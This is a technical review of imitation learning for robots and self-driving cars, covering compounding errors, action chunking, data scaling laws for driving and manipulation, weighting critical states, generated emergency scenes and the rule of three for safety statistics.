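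A learner that copies the expert also subtracts 0.6y. In System 1, the influence of y on x helped pull x back to zero, and the copied action removes that influence. If x is slightly off, what happens next depends on a number a, the learner's own response to x. Each step multiplies the offset by 1.4 + a in System 1 and by a − 0.9 in System 2. The expert for System 1 uses a = −1.4 and the expert for System 2 uses a = 0.9, so each removes the offset in one step. But either response would multiply the offset's size by 2.3 per step in the other system. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes the offset's size grow by 15% a step in both systems, turning 1 cm into almost 11 metres after 50 steps.

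In the full construction, half of the runs start in a separate region where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. This approximation error causes the initial offset, leaving x slightly off zero.

The learner could avoid the problem by doing nothing, since both systems are stable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation of their hard system, where random actions kept the deviation smaller than any learned policy did. But a policy that ignored the demonstrations would fail at almost any real task.

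### Escape conditions

The result holds only for simple policies. A learner with memory can watch how x changes after one action, work out which system it is in and respond correctly from then on. It can also alternate between a = −1.4 and a = 0.9, one of which removes the offset. A policy without memory can do something similar by switching abruptly between the two responses as the size of the offset changes, but such a policy is not smooth.

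Random choice also works in most runs, but its rare failures should worry a safety engineer. If the policy picks between the two responses at random with equal odds, the offset has a 50% chance of vanishing at each step. After ten steps, only about one run in 1,000 still has an offset, but that offset is more than 4,000 times its original size. The average offset across all runs still grows by 15% a step. Random choice concentrates the damage in a few runs, which helps only if there is a limit to how bad one run can be.

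A learner that knew the dynamics could keep errors from compounding by restricting itself to policies that keep the real system stable. Better data can also be enough. If the demonstrations had included runs with x slightly off zero, they would have shown the correct response directly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert keeps the system stable and the expert's runs are spread widely and smoothly enough over the surrounding states.

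The problem is worse for systems that are unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound for these systems that grows as 2ᵀ, again up to a ceiling. In the worst case, the bound applies to every policy, whatever its memory or randomness. The learner needs different data or a chance to interact with the system.

Dividing a continuous action into bins, as Waymo's motion tokens do, makes exact matching possible again but leaves a rounding error in every action. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) finds that the performance lost to rounding grows only as a power of the horizon if the system is stable and the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the state. Only some ways of choosing the bins meet the smoothness condition.

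### Action chunks and deliberate noise

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two practical remedies that these theorems suggest. For systems that are stable without feedback, they recommend action chunking. Under their assumptions, if the chunks are long enough, the robot's total error in use is at most a constant times its error on the expert's runs, where the constant does not depend on the horizon. The chunks can be fairly short, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

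For example, a system might multiply any offset by 0.8 at each step when left alone, while a flawed policy responds to an offset x by adding 0.3x. If the policy acts on a new observation at every step, the offset grows by a factor of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per step, and 1 cm becomes 117 cm after 50 steps, as before.

If the same policy instead plans ten actions at a time, using an incorrect prediction that its actions shrink the offset by 30% a step, its planned actions are 0.3x, 0.21x, 0.147x and so on. These actions fade regardless of the real offset, and the system's own stability then shrinks the offset. Each chunk reduces the offset to about a third of its starting value, and after 50 steps it is about 0.05 mm. The policy is no more accurate than before, but it has fewer opportunities to react wrongly to its own errors.

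The benefit comes from carrying out the predicted actions, so a policy that predicts a long chunk but replans after the first action does not get the guarantee. Waymo's research model replans this way, so its good results in simulation must come from something else, such as the large amount of data or the rule for choosing among plans.

Chunks make errors worse in a system that is unstable without feedback, because deviations grow while nobody corrects them. For these systems, Zhang and colleagues use a computer to add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during demonstrations, but record the actions the expert intended. The data then show how the expert recovers. Random noise is effective because it pushes the system furthest in the directions where deviations grow most, which is where the learner most needs examples.

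Some demonstrations must stay free of noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner trained only on noisy runs can keep an error that no amount of extra data removes, because the noise shifts the average path away from the one the expert would have taken without it. They also assume that the expert can keep the system stable despite the noise. In tests on simulated running robots, where the expert was a program, a single round of noisy data collection matched or beat methods that collect new data after each round of training. With a human expert on a real road, the method would require making the car swerve slightly, which limits how much noise is acceptable. Pomerleau's shifted camera images provided examples of recovery without that risk.

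It is uncertain whether real robots meet the condition for chunking. Zhang and colleagues argue that many do, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each commanded position. But Goyal measured how small action errors spread in 12 manipulation tasks and found few states in which they clearly shrank. In states with a clear trend, errors often grew, but most of the growth came early, so extrapolating from the first few steps would greatly overstate the later deviation. Assuming a constant 10% growth per step therefore illustrates the risk of compounding but is a poor description of typical robots.

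### Evidence from experiments

If compounding were the main reason single-step policies fail, more data should help, because it makes errors smaller and smaller errors take longer to grow. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested this with OCBench, which has 28 simulated manipulation tasks. Unlimited human demonstrations would be too expensive to collect, so they wrote programs that imitate some features of human demonstrations. The programs follow smooth paths, vary their strategy from run to run, and occasionally make a mistake and recover. One graphics processor can simulate up to 200,000 steps a second, so a policy can train on fresh demonstrations throughout.

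Even with this unlimited supply, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on both tasks in the comparison, so a shortage of demonstrations cannot explain their failure. Policies that carried out chunks of 25 actions did far better.

More data sometimes reduced success. On one block-moving task, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly but significantly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same source. Making the network four times larger did not remove the effect. Park and Levine suggest that an overfitted policy may stay closer to individual demonstrations and so avoid drifting into unfamiliar states, but they have not established this.

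Park and Levine also tested a policy that acted on old observations, like the one Lazzati and colleagues used, but with a random delay of up to nine steps. It did well, though not as well as chunks. Because this policy makes as many separate decisions as an ordinary single-step policy, they conclude that compounding errors may not fully explain the advantage of chunks.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the delayed policy is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, acting on older observations limits compounding just as much as chunking does, because an older observation has had less time to accumulate the policy's errors. In their analysis, a delay of k steps reduces the worst-case growth over T steps from the order of 2ᵀ to the order of (k + 1)^(T/k). For 50 steps and a delay of ten, it falls from about 10¹⁵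 to about 160,000. The success of delayed policies rules out the idea that chunks help only by reducing the number of decisions, but chunks could still help by limiting how errors compound.

Delay also does not always work as well as chunking. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on human demonstrations of a simulated task in which a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. Single-step policies succeeded in 28% of runs, policies with a fixed delay in 52% and chunked policies in 75%. Randomly varying the delay raised success to 72%. They attribute this improvement to averaging, since a policy that uses observations of different ages behaves like a group of slightly different policies whose errors partly cancel.

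Park and Levine obtained more direct evidence by changing the demonstrations. The program that produced the original data followed a plan that a policy could not infer from a single observation. When they had the program draw a new plan at every step, the gap between single-step and chunked policies narrowed but did not close, which suggests that both hidden plans and compounding contribute to the gap. Zeng and colleagues found that the balance depends on the amount of data, with compounding playing a large part at 100 demonstrations and the nature of the expert mattering more beyond 200.

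Hidden plans also violate an assumption of the log-loss result, because a policy without memory cannot reproduce an expert who is following such a plan. In Park and Levine's tests, policies given past observations, which should fix this problem, predicted the demonstrations more accurately but could still perform worse when they controlled the robot. In another test, they only rescaled the inputs, without changing the information in them. Prediction error on the demonstrations stayed almost the same, but success rates differed widely. Errors measured in the states that each policy reached by itself tracked success better, as expected if policy-induced shift was affecting performance.

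Park and Levine acknowledge that their programs do not perfectly reproduce human behaviour, but Lazzati and colleagues found the same gap between single-step and chunked policies with human demonstrations. There is less evidence from human data that larger datasets cause harm. Park and Levine cite driving and robotics researchers who had reported such harm earlier, but who suspected that their larger datasets also differed in content.

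## How much demonstration data is needed

Policies usually improve with more demonstrations, but the gains shrink as the data grow, and extra demonstrations occasionally do harm. How much data is enough depends on diversity and model size as well as volume. *Volume* is the number of hours or demonstrations, and *diversity* is the number of different situations they cover. A thousand recordings of one pedestrian crossing have the same volume as one recording of each of a thousand crossings, but much less diversity. *Model size* is the number of adjustable weights, which limits how much a policy can learn from the data. When a study changes two of these at once, readers can't tell which one produced the result.

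### Power laws and floors

In many areas of machine learning, the test error E falls with the amount of training data N along a *power law*:

E(N) = β N⁻ᶜ

where β and c are positive constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Every doubling of the data then cuts the error by the same percentage. With c = 0.4 the cut is 24%, and halving the error takes almost six times as much data. The worst-case loss for behaviour cloning, |S|T²/N, is also a power law in N, with c = 1, so there each doubling halves the loss.

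Errors rarely fall all the way to zero, because drivers differ, cameras miss things and a small network cannot represent everything. A *power law with a floor* adds a constant for the error that would remain with unlimited data:

E(N) = β N⁻ᶜ + E∞

More data reduces only the first term. If both terms are 0.5, doubling the data cuts the total error by 12%. Once the first term has fallen to 0.05, doubling the data cuts the total by only 2%. The floor is hard to detect when data are scarce, so forecasts from small experiments tend to be too optimistic.

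### From 16 to 8,192 hours of driving

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, fitted such a curve to recordings that NVIDIA gathered in more than ten countries. They trained a network on ten datasets, doubling in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. The network received a front camera image, the car's current motion and a command such as "turn", and predicted a single path for the next three seconds. The main measure was endpoint error, the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds.

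With all 8,192 hours of driving data, the endpoint error was 0.91 metres. The team calculated that cutting the error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000, or 31 years of continuous driving.

The requirement rises so steeply because of the floor. The fitted curve is

E(h) = 1.358 h⁻⁰·³⁹⁶ + 0.543

where h is the number of hours and the error with 16 hours of data counts as 1. At 8,192 hours the first term is 0.038 and the total is 0.581. A 1% improvement must remove about 0.006 from the first term, which takes some 4,200 more hours. A 5% improvement must remove 0.029 of the remaining 0.038, which takes about 289,000. (These figures differ slightly from the published ones because the published coefficients are rounded.) Unlimited data would remove the whole first term and reduce the error by 0.038/0.581, or 6.6%, from 91 to 85 centimetres.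 On this curve, no amount of driving can produce a 7% improvement. Without the floor, the 5% improvement would have taken only about 1,100 more hours.

The error floor is an extrapolation, and it depends on how error is measured. For the share of predictions that end more than two metres off, the team's fitted curve leaves room for a 13% reduction. Reaching a given error level may also take more data than the curve implies. The team predicted from the datasets of up to 2,048 hours that 4,793 hours would bring the error down to a level that actually took 8,192 hours.

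The team enlarged the part of the network that processes the images, which raised the total from 18.4 to 31.5 million weights. The larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so the floor of 0.543 is a limit of the smaller network, not of driving in general. For a team close to such a floor, enlarging the network may reduce the error much more cheaply than collecting more driving data.

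The average also combines manoeuvres with very different errors. The smaller network's endpoint error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns. Lane keeping made up about 92% of the data and lane changes 3%, so the full dataset held only about 250 hours of lane changes.

Naumann and colleagues then let the networks drive in a photorealistic simulator, in two highway scenarios with little traffic, and measured how far the car went before it left the road. The distance grew with the training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at around 1 km, although the open-loop error kept falling as the data doubled five more times. A car at 100 km/h covers 1 km in 36 seconds, so the test still left room for improvement. Larger networks and altered training images did not remove the plateau, which the team attributes partly to policy-induced shift.

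Zheng and colleagues (2024) had already found the same split in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Using about 30,000 hours of driving, they found that performance followed a power law in the amount of training data in open-loop tests but not in closed-loop ones.

### Waymo's 447,000 hours

Baniodeh and colleagues had about 55 times as much driving data as the NVIDIA team, and the number of closed-loop failures kept falling throughout the range they tested. They ran each policy through 30-second simulated scenes and counted a run as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

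However, the Waymo team plotted failures against the computation used in training, not against hours of driving. They trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million weights to find the best balance of model size and data at each level of computation. With ten times the computation, the best balance was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on 2.8 times as many examples. The study therefore shows that larger models trained on more data drive better in simulation, but not how much more driving data would help a model of fixed size, which is what the NVIDIA team measured. Waymo's curves also needed a floor, a level below which failures do not fall, and the team warns that its range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop driving.

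Model size alone probably does not explain the different results. Waymo's study included models far smaller than either NVIDIA network, and enlarging NVIDIA's network did not raise its performance plateau.

The difference in inputs is a more plausible cause. Waymo's models receive processed scenes instead of images, so simulated inputs presumably resemble recorded ones closely. NVIDIA's networks were trained on real camera images and then drove on rendered ones, which adds an external shift. But processed inputs do not guarantee steady improvement with more data. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained behaviour-cloning policies on between 100 and 80,000 processed scenes from Waymo's public dataset, each nine seconds long. Closed-loop scores largely stopped improving after 10,000 to 20,000 scenes, or 25 to 50 hours of driving. The rate of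 collisions with other vehicles fell from 10.7% with 1,000 training scenes to 7.3% with 10,000, and was still 7.3% with 80,000.

The form of a planner's output may also affect how much it gains from more data. NVIDIA's network predicts one path, whereas Waymo's system chooses among 128. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared a single-path planner with a diffusion planner, using demonstrations from a simulator. The diffusion planner was slightly worse with little data. Beyond about 8,000 scenes, the single-path planner improved more slowly, while the diffusion planner kept improving up to the largest dataset. *SimScale* (2025), which added simulated driving to a fixed amount of real driving, also found that planners able to represent several options gained more from the extra data.

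Finally, the test scenarios differ. NVIDIA's car kept going until it left the road, so its errors could compound without a time limit. Waymo's runs ended after 30 seconds, and the team chose scenes that were interesting and varied. Predicting other road users better can prevent more failures in such scenes, but it does not help a car that is drifting off an almost empty highway. No study has changed these factors one at a time in the same system, so the cause of NVIDIA's plateau remains uncertain.

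A large model can also do worse than a small one trained on the same data. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, trained a 50-million-weight and a 7-billion-weight version of one driving network on up to 70 million recorded frames. With 70,000 frames, the two had almost the same average path error, about 2.6 metres. With 700,000 frames, the large version's error was 2.14 metres and the small version's was 1.75. With 70 million frames, the large version's error was slightly lower, at 1.22 metres against 1.26.

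Li and colleagues argue that actions alone give a large model too little to learn from, because each image comes with only a few numbers to predict. They therefore trained two other models to predict future camera images as well. At 70 million frames, this reduced one model's path error from 1.48 to 1.06 metres, but the other's only from 1.11 to 1.06. They write that models trained on actions alone levelled off early, but only the first model's path error clearly did. All these path errors come from open-loop tests.

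Some of the data can come from other people's driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of road users around a Waymo car, then tested how well the models predicted the car's own movements. Ten miles of these observations were as useful for training as two to three miles of the Waymo car's driving. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors on roads where its cars drove, so recordings from other sensors or roads may be less useful.

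### New places or more repeats

Someone has to perform every demonstration for a robot arm, whereas driving logs accumulate as a fleet drives, so robotics researchers have studied closely which demonstrations are worth recording. The claim that new environments and objects matter more than repeated demonstrations comes from Lin, Hu and colleagues' *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They collected over 40,000 human demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In the main experiment, people poured water into a mug or placed a computer mouse on its pad in 32 environments, with a different bottle or mouse in each. The team trained policies on different subsets of these demonstrations and tested them only in new environments with new objects.

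The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of environment-object pairs. Recording more demonstrations of the same pairs helped only up to 50 per pair. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores stopped rising at totals of 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations. The team then recorded 50 demonstrations for each of 32 pairs in two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. This took four people one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials, respectively.

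Before these policies learned from the 1,600 demonstrations, the part that reads images had already learned from a large collection of ordinary pictures. Without that earlier training, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Larger versions of this part also scored higher, with 0.66 for the small version, 0.81 for the medium and 0.90 for the large. Enlarging the part that generates actions did not produce a similar gain.

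A 10% failure rate would be unacceptable in most safety-critical work, and reducing it could take many more demonstrations. Lin and colleagues' curve implies that raising the score for placing the mouse to 0.99 would take 1,191 environment-object pairs. At 50 demonstrations per pair, that is about 60,000 instead of 1,600. Lin and colleagues did not test this forecast.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, give a reason to doubt it. They collected 1,600 human demonstrations for each of four tasks and, in two of them, varied the number of object types from 1 to 16. Curves that level off fitted the results better than a pure power law. If Lin and colleagues' tasks behave the same way, a score of 0.99 may be out of reach however many places the team visits. The evidence from both studies is thin. Wu and colleagues had only five points per curve, and Lin and colleagues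 did not fit a curve that levels off because six points were too few.

Other work shows that only some kinds of diversity help. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew three samples of equal size from a collection of over a million demonstrations by human operators, trained a robot model on each, and then fine-tuned all three models on the same four tasks. The average score was 0.33 for a sample from few scenes, 0.36 for a sample of the tasks most similar to the test tasks, and 0.46 for a sample spread over the whole collection. The broad sample scored highest even though only 59% of its demonstrations showed the tested skills, compared with 71% for the sample of similar tasks.

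With diverse data, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100,000 to 1 million still raised Shi and colleagues' score from 0.47 to 0.58. They also found that using several types of robot was not essential and that differences in speed between demonstrators made learning harder. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) likewise finds that variety in the paths people demonstrate helps up to a point and then hurts.

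Simulation makes it easier to vary one factor at a time, but the results conflict. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), the policy stopped improving as demonstrations were added in a fixed set of simulated worlds, but it kept improving when 1,000 demonstrations were spread over more worlds, from 10 up to 1,000. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), more demonstrations helped and more environments had little effect. The number of demonstrations per environment may explain part of the difference. MolmoB0T's 10,000 to 50,000 demonstrations came from 5,000 environments, so each environment had only 2 to 10, far below the 50 at which Lin and colleagues' scores levelled off. Each environment also contained several rooms, so even a small set of environments may have had plenty of visual variety.

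Evidence from real homes favours collecting demonstrations in more places. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a study in which Black and colleagues increased the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of samples fixed. Performance in unseen homes generally improved. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) finds that filming the same demonstrations from several angles has a similar effect to changing the scene, so this is an option when new places are hard to reach.

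The largest collections are now far bigger than any of these. Gao and colleagues cite Generalist AI, a company that reports more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation data. They also note that few experiments vary quantity and diversity independently while keeping the training procedure fixed. The figure of 50 demonstrations per place is therefore best treated as a starting point for simple tabletop tasks, and Lin and colleagues, who proposed it, expect harder tasks to need more.

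### Amounts and results compared

| Study | Task | Source of demonstrations | Amount | Result | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | Driving from camera images | Recorded road driving | 16 to 8,192 hours | Endpoint error still falling slowly at 8,192 hours | Open-loop |
| Naumann and colleagues | Highway lane keeping | Recorded road driving | 16 to 8,192 hours | No improvement after 256 hours | Closed-loop, simulation |
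| Zheng and colleagues | Driving | Recorded road driving | About 30,000 hours | Power law in open-loop tests only | Both |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Driving from processed scenes | Human safety drivers | 447,000 hours | Failures still falling as model and data grow together | Closed-loop, simulation |
| Jeon and colleagues | Driving from processed scenes | Recorded road driving | 100 to 80,000 scenes (up to 200 hours) | Little improvement after 10,000 to 20,000 scenes | Closed-loop, simulation |
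| Li and colleagues | Driving from camera images | Recorded road driving | 70,000 to 70 million frames | Larger network's path error worse only at 700,000 frames | Open-loop |
| Lin and colleagues | Four tabletop tasks | People with hand-held grippers | 1,600 per task, in 32 places | 85% to 92.5% success | Closed-loop, real robots |
| Wu and colleagues | Four tasks in cluttered scenes | People with hand-held grippers | 1,600 per task, 16 object types | 87% to 92% success | Closed-loop, real robots |
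| Shi and colleagues | Four household tasks | Human robot operators | 100,000 to 1 million for pretraining | Score rose from 0.47 to 0.58 | Closed-loop, real robots |
| *MolmoB0T* | Picking up objects | Simulation | 10,000 to 50,000, in 5,000 environments | Improved with more demonstrations | Closed-loop, simulation and real robots |
| *Real2Worlds2Real* | Manipulation | Simulation | 1,000, in 10 to 1,000 worlds | Improved with more worlds | Closed-loop, 100 unseen scenes |

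## Rare and critical situations

Most hours in a driving dataset show ordinary driving, and another thousand hours mostly add more of the same. Safety depends more on situations that are rare, critical or both. A *rare* state seldom occurs, and a *critical* state is one in which a small error in the action changes the outcome. A camel beside an empty road is rare but not critical, because a car that slows down early has many safe options. The last few metres before a busy crossing are critical, yet drivers pass through them every day. Engineers can find common critical states in the records and give them more weight in training, but states that are both rare and critical may not be in the records.

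### How often the data miss a rare event

Suppose that drivers meet a certain event, such as a car coming the wrong way down a motorway, at random about once in 10,000 hours. The chance that a dataset of h hours contains no example is

P(none) = e^(−h/10,000)

If an event occurs on average once every 10,000 hours, the chance that 1,800 hours of data contain no example of it is e^(−0.18), or about 84%. For the 8,192 hours that Naumann and colleagues used, the chance is still 44%. A 95% chance of recording the event at least once requires about 30,000 hours.

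Waymo's 447,000 hours of data would contain about 45 examples on average. If each lasts ten seconds, they total 7.5 minutes, or one part in 3.6 million of the data, which is too little to noticeably affect the average loss.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time. In 1,800 hours, that is at most about 32 minutes. Each kind of danger takes up only part of that time, since it includes sudden lane changes, oncoming cars, blocked roads and all other dangerous situations.

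### Measuring how critical a state is

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, define the criticality of a state as the most that a small change to the expert's action can worsen the expected outcome:

C(s) = max Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a), over all δ with |δⱼ| ≤ εⱼ

Here a is the expert's action in state s, δ is a disturbance added to it, and εⱼ is the limit on the disturbance to each control j. Q is the expected score of the run after a given action. A successful run scores −1 and a failed one 0, so a higher Q is worse. Without discounting, Q is minus the probability of success. Suppose the expert's action leads to success 95% of the time, and the worst small disturbance reduces this to 30%. The criticality is then −0.30 − (−0.95) = 0.65. If it only reduces success to 94%, the criticality is 0.01.

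To estimate Q, the team froze a trained imitation policy and used RL to train a second policy, the adversary, to make the task fail by adding small disturbances to the imitation policy's actions. The adversary keeps adding disturbances for the rest of the run, so the estimate reflects the effect of many disturbances rather than just one.

In a simulated hammering task, the score peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle, before it touched anything. A slight misalignment at that point leads to a poor grip, and the hammer falls. Simple rules of thumb did not reliably find such moments. When the team gave more weight to states where the gripper was near the object, average success over four tasks fell to 2%.

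Ciftci and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why criticality is a sensible weight. If the expert's action is locally the best one, the outcome varies smoothly with the action, and the policy's errors are small, then

expert's return − policy's return ≤ K × average of [ C(s) × (action error)² ] + small terms

where the average runs over the states that the expert visits, and K depends on the discount factor and the size of the allowed disturbance. The bound applies to the exact criticality, not to the estimate that the adversary provides.

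Weighting errors by criticality would give the policy that never braked for a pedestrian the higher error, even though its average loss was lower. If the pedestrian frames have a criticality of 0.9 and all others 0.01, its weighted error is 0.0225, compared with 0.0004 for the policy that was slightly off in ordinary traffic. These figures are only an illustration, because the theorem does not apply to errors as large as 5 m/s².

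In simulation, the team tested using the scores to draw critical states more often during training and, separately, to keep only a quarter of the recorded states, favouring critical ones. The table gives success rates over 100 runs per task.

| Task | All states, equal weight | All states, weighted by criticality | Random quarter | Quarter chosen by criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 68% | 91% | 73% | 83% |
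| Turning a tap | 39% | 47% | 41% | 43% |
| Inserting a peg | 26% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Hammering a nail | 61% | 83% | 60% | 77% |
| Average | 48.5% | 61.5% | 47.0% | 54.0% |

A random quarter of the data worked almost as well on average as the full dataset, so much of the data was redundant. Choosing the data by criticality added another seven points. Neither use helped with the peg task, where the original policy was already relatively accurate in critical states.

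On a real robot, people recorded 70 demonstrations of stacking cubes and 100 of hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Weighting raised success from 14 to 19 out of 25 runs for stacking and from 14 to 22 for hanging. The improvement in stacking could easily be due to chance, but the improvement in hanging is harder to explain that way.

Training the adversary took 50 runs on the real robot for one task and 150 for the other, and the adversary tried to make every run fail. Nobody could do this with a car on a public road, so a driving version would need a simulator. Weighting also cannot create recoveries that the demonstrations lack, such as a swerve around an oncoming car that no recorded driver ever made.

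### Collisions with vehicles that the system had detected

A driving system can hit another vehicle because it fails to detect the vehicle or because it plans a bad path around it. Seyam and colleagues measured the share of collisions due to each cause in SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two networks that plan a path from camera images. They used NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that recreates recorded streets and adds a vehicle on a collision course.

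DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle before 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive had done so before 95.8%. Side-on threats were the clearest example of crashing despite detection, because DiffusionDrive detected them best but still crashed in half of the runs.

The team counted a vehicle as detected if the network found it in at least half of the checks between 5 and 35 metres. Raising the threshold to 70% lowered DiffusionDrive's share to 89.3%, so the finding does not depend much on the exact threshold. However, if a network locates a car correctly but misjudges its speed, which is also a perception error, this analysis would count the resulting crash as a planning failure.

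### Generating dangerous scenes

If planning is the weak point and the logs contain few emergencies, engineers can create artificial ones. Seyam and colleagues designed emergencies to exploit the weaknesses of a particular planner. Searching for them with the full planner would have required rendering camera video for every candidate scene, which takes about 1.4 GPU-hours per scene. So they copied the part of the network that plans the path and attached a small adapter that gives it the positions of roads and vehicles instead of images.

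The computer could then adjust another vehicle's steering and acceleration step by step until that vehicle came as close as possible to the path the planner would choose. The team also searched for the escape path that stayed on the road and kept the car furthest from the attacking vehicle. They rejected the 15% of attacks in which no path could keep the car four metres clear of the attacker after a one-second reaction delay. For each planner, they rendered 50 of the remaining scenes and fine-tuned its planning layers on a mix of these scenes and ordinary driving.

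In NeuroNCAP, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. Their collision rates on ordinary recorded drives hardly changed. The NeuroNCAP rates come from staged near-collisions, so they cannot be converted into crashes per mile.

Each planner's collision rate fell less with scenes made for the other planner than with scenes made for itself. The difference was larger for DiffusionDrive, whose rate fell by 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3, than for SparseDrive, whose rate fell by 12.3 points instead of 15.8. Two planners are too few to establish how much it usually matters to target scenes at a specific planner. Fifty scripted scenes with stationary and oncoming vehicles, aimed at neither planner, reduced the rates to 17.9% for SparseDrive and 34.3% for DiffusionDrive.

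In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) also generated scenes without targeting a planner. They rebuilt 53 recorded street scenes as editable 3D models, then sent a vehicle into the path of the recorded car, timed so that the two would collide if the car drove as it had in the recording. A path-planning program computed a swerve, or a simpler rule made the car brake. After SparseDrive was trained on 100 such scenes, its collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The rate for UniAD, another planner, fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

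UniAD had learned the computed responses well by open-loop standards. On held-out dangerous scenes, its path error after three seconds fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres. SparseDrive's error on the same scenes rose from 2.0 to 2.4 metres, although it was the planner that became much safer in closed-loop tests.

Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive gained more because it chooses among a fixed set of typical paths, to which they had added evasive ones. Adding these paths without the training raised collisions to 57.0%, so the training was essential. The researchers did not test whether UniAD would benefit from a similar change.

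The training that improved SparseDrive also raised its path error after three seconds on ordinary recorded drives, from 0.95 to 1.62 metres. The team also picked the training stage at which closed-loop performance peaked, which may overstate the improvement. The two studies' collision rates are not directly comparable, because SparseDrive started at 28.0% in one and 52.7% in the other on nominally the same benchmark.

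### Does a computed escape count as expert evidence?

In both studies, the planner learned its emergency responses from a program. Gawas and colleagues define an expert broadly enough to include such programs, but a program's output is not evidence of what a skilled driver would do. Theocharous and colleagues acknowledge that their program does not model human driving style, passenger comfort or the full dynamics of the car.

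The program that Seyam and colleagues used differs from a human expert in two other ways. It computes the escape with the attacker's whole path already fixed, whereas a driver has to guess what the other car will do. It also maximises distance from the attacker, an objective that the researchers wrote by hand, although demonstrations were supposed to spare designers from writing such objectives. Maximising distance is reasonable with one attacking vehicle and a free lane, but it is little help in deciding whether to brake hard with a lorry close behind.

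Seyam and colleagues tested how much the source of the response matters by training DiffusionDrive on the same scripted scenes with three different labels. The collision rate was 30.8% with the computed escape, 33.1% when the label was always to brake as hard as possible, and 34.3% with paths refined from a model of recorded driving. These differences are small compared with the drop to 19.2% from using targeted scenes with the computed escape. For avoiding a single vehicle, the choice of situation therefore mattered more than the source of the response.

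An evasive manoeuvre computed by an algorithm can be used as training data when a simulator can check the outcome, such as whether a collision occurs. The evidence that the manoeuvre is safe comes from this check rather than from expertise. A simulator cannot provide this check when the right action depends on judgement, such as how much risk to impose on a cyclist to protect a passenger, so human evidence is harder to replace in those cases.

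Another approach keeps the human driver's response and generates only the missing images. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from real recordings of unusual events, estimates the car's path from the front-camera video, and generates the views that side cameras would have recorded. The method also works on ordinary dashcam footage, although the driver may not be an expert.

Liu and colleagues tested a large driving model in closed-loop simulations of unusual events, where it collided in 58.8% of cases before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen drives accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the rate to 11.1%. Adding rare events with generated side views reduced it to zero. The percentages are consistent with a total of only about 18 events; if so, the rare-event data prevented two collisions. Adding more rare events from a different source raised the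 rate to 5.6%, or about one collision. Liu and colleagues conclude that extra data help when they match the situations in which the model needs to improve.

### The rule of three

A policy may need only 50 well-chosen scenes to improve, but showing that it is safe takes far more data. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure, and p is its unknown probability of failing in any one trial. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

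(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. After 300 approaches to a crossing without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 1%. If Liu and colleagues' model did avoid a collision in all 18 events, its true collision rate in such events could be as high as about 15%.

The same rule applies to fatal crashes per mile. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Vehicles with human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

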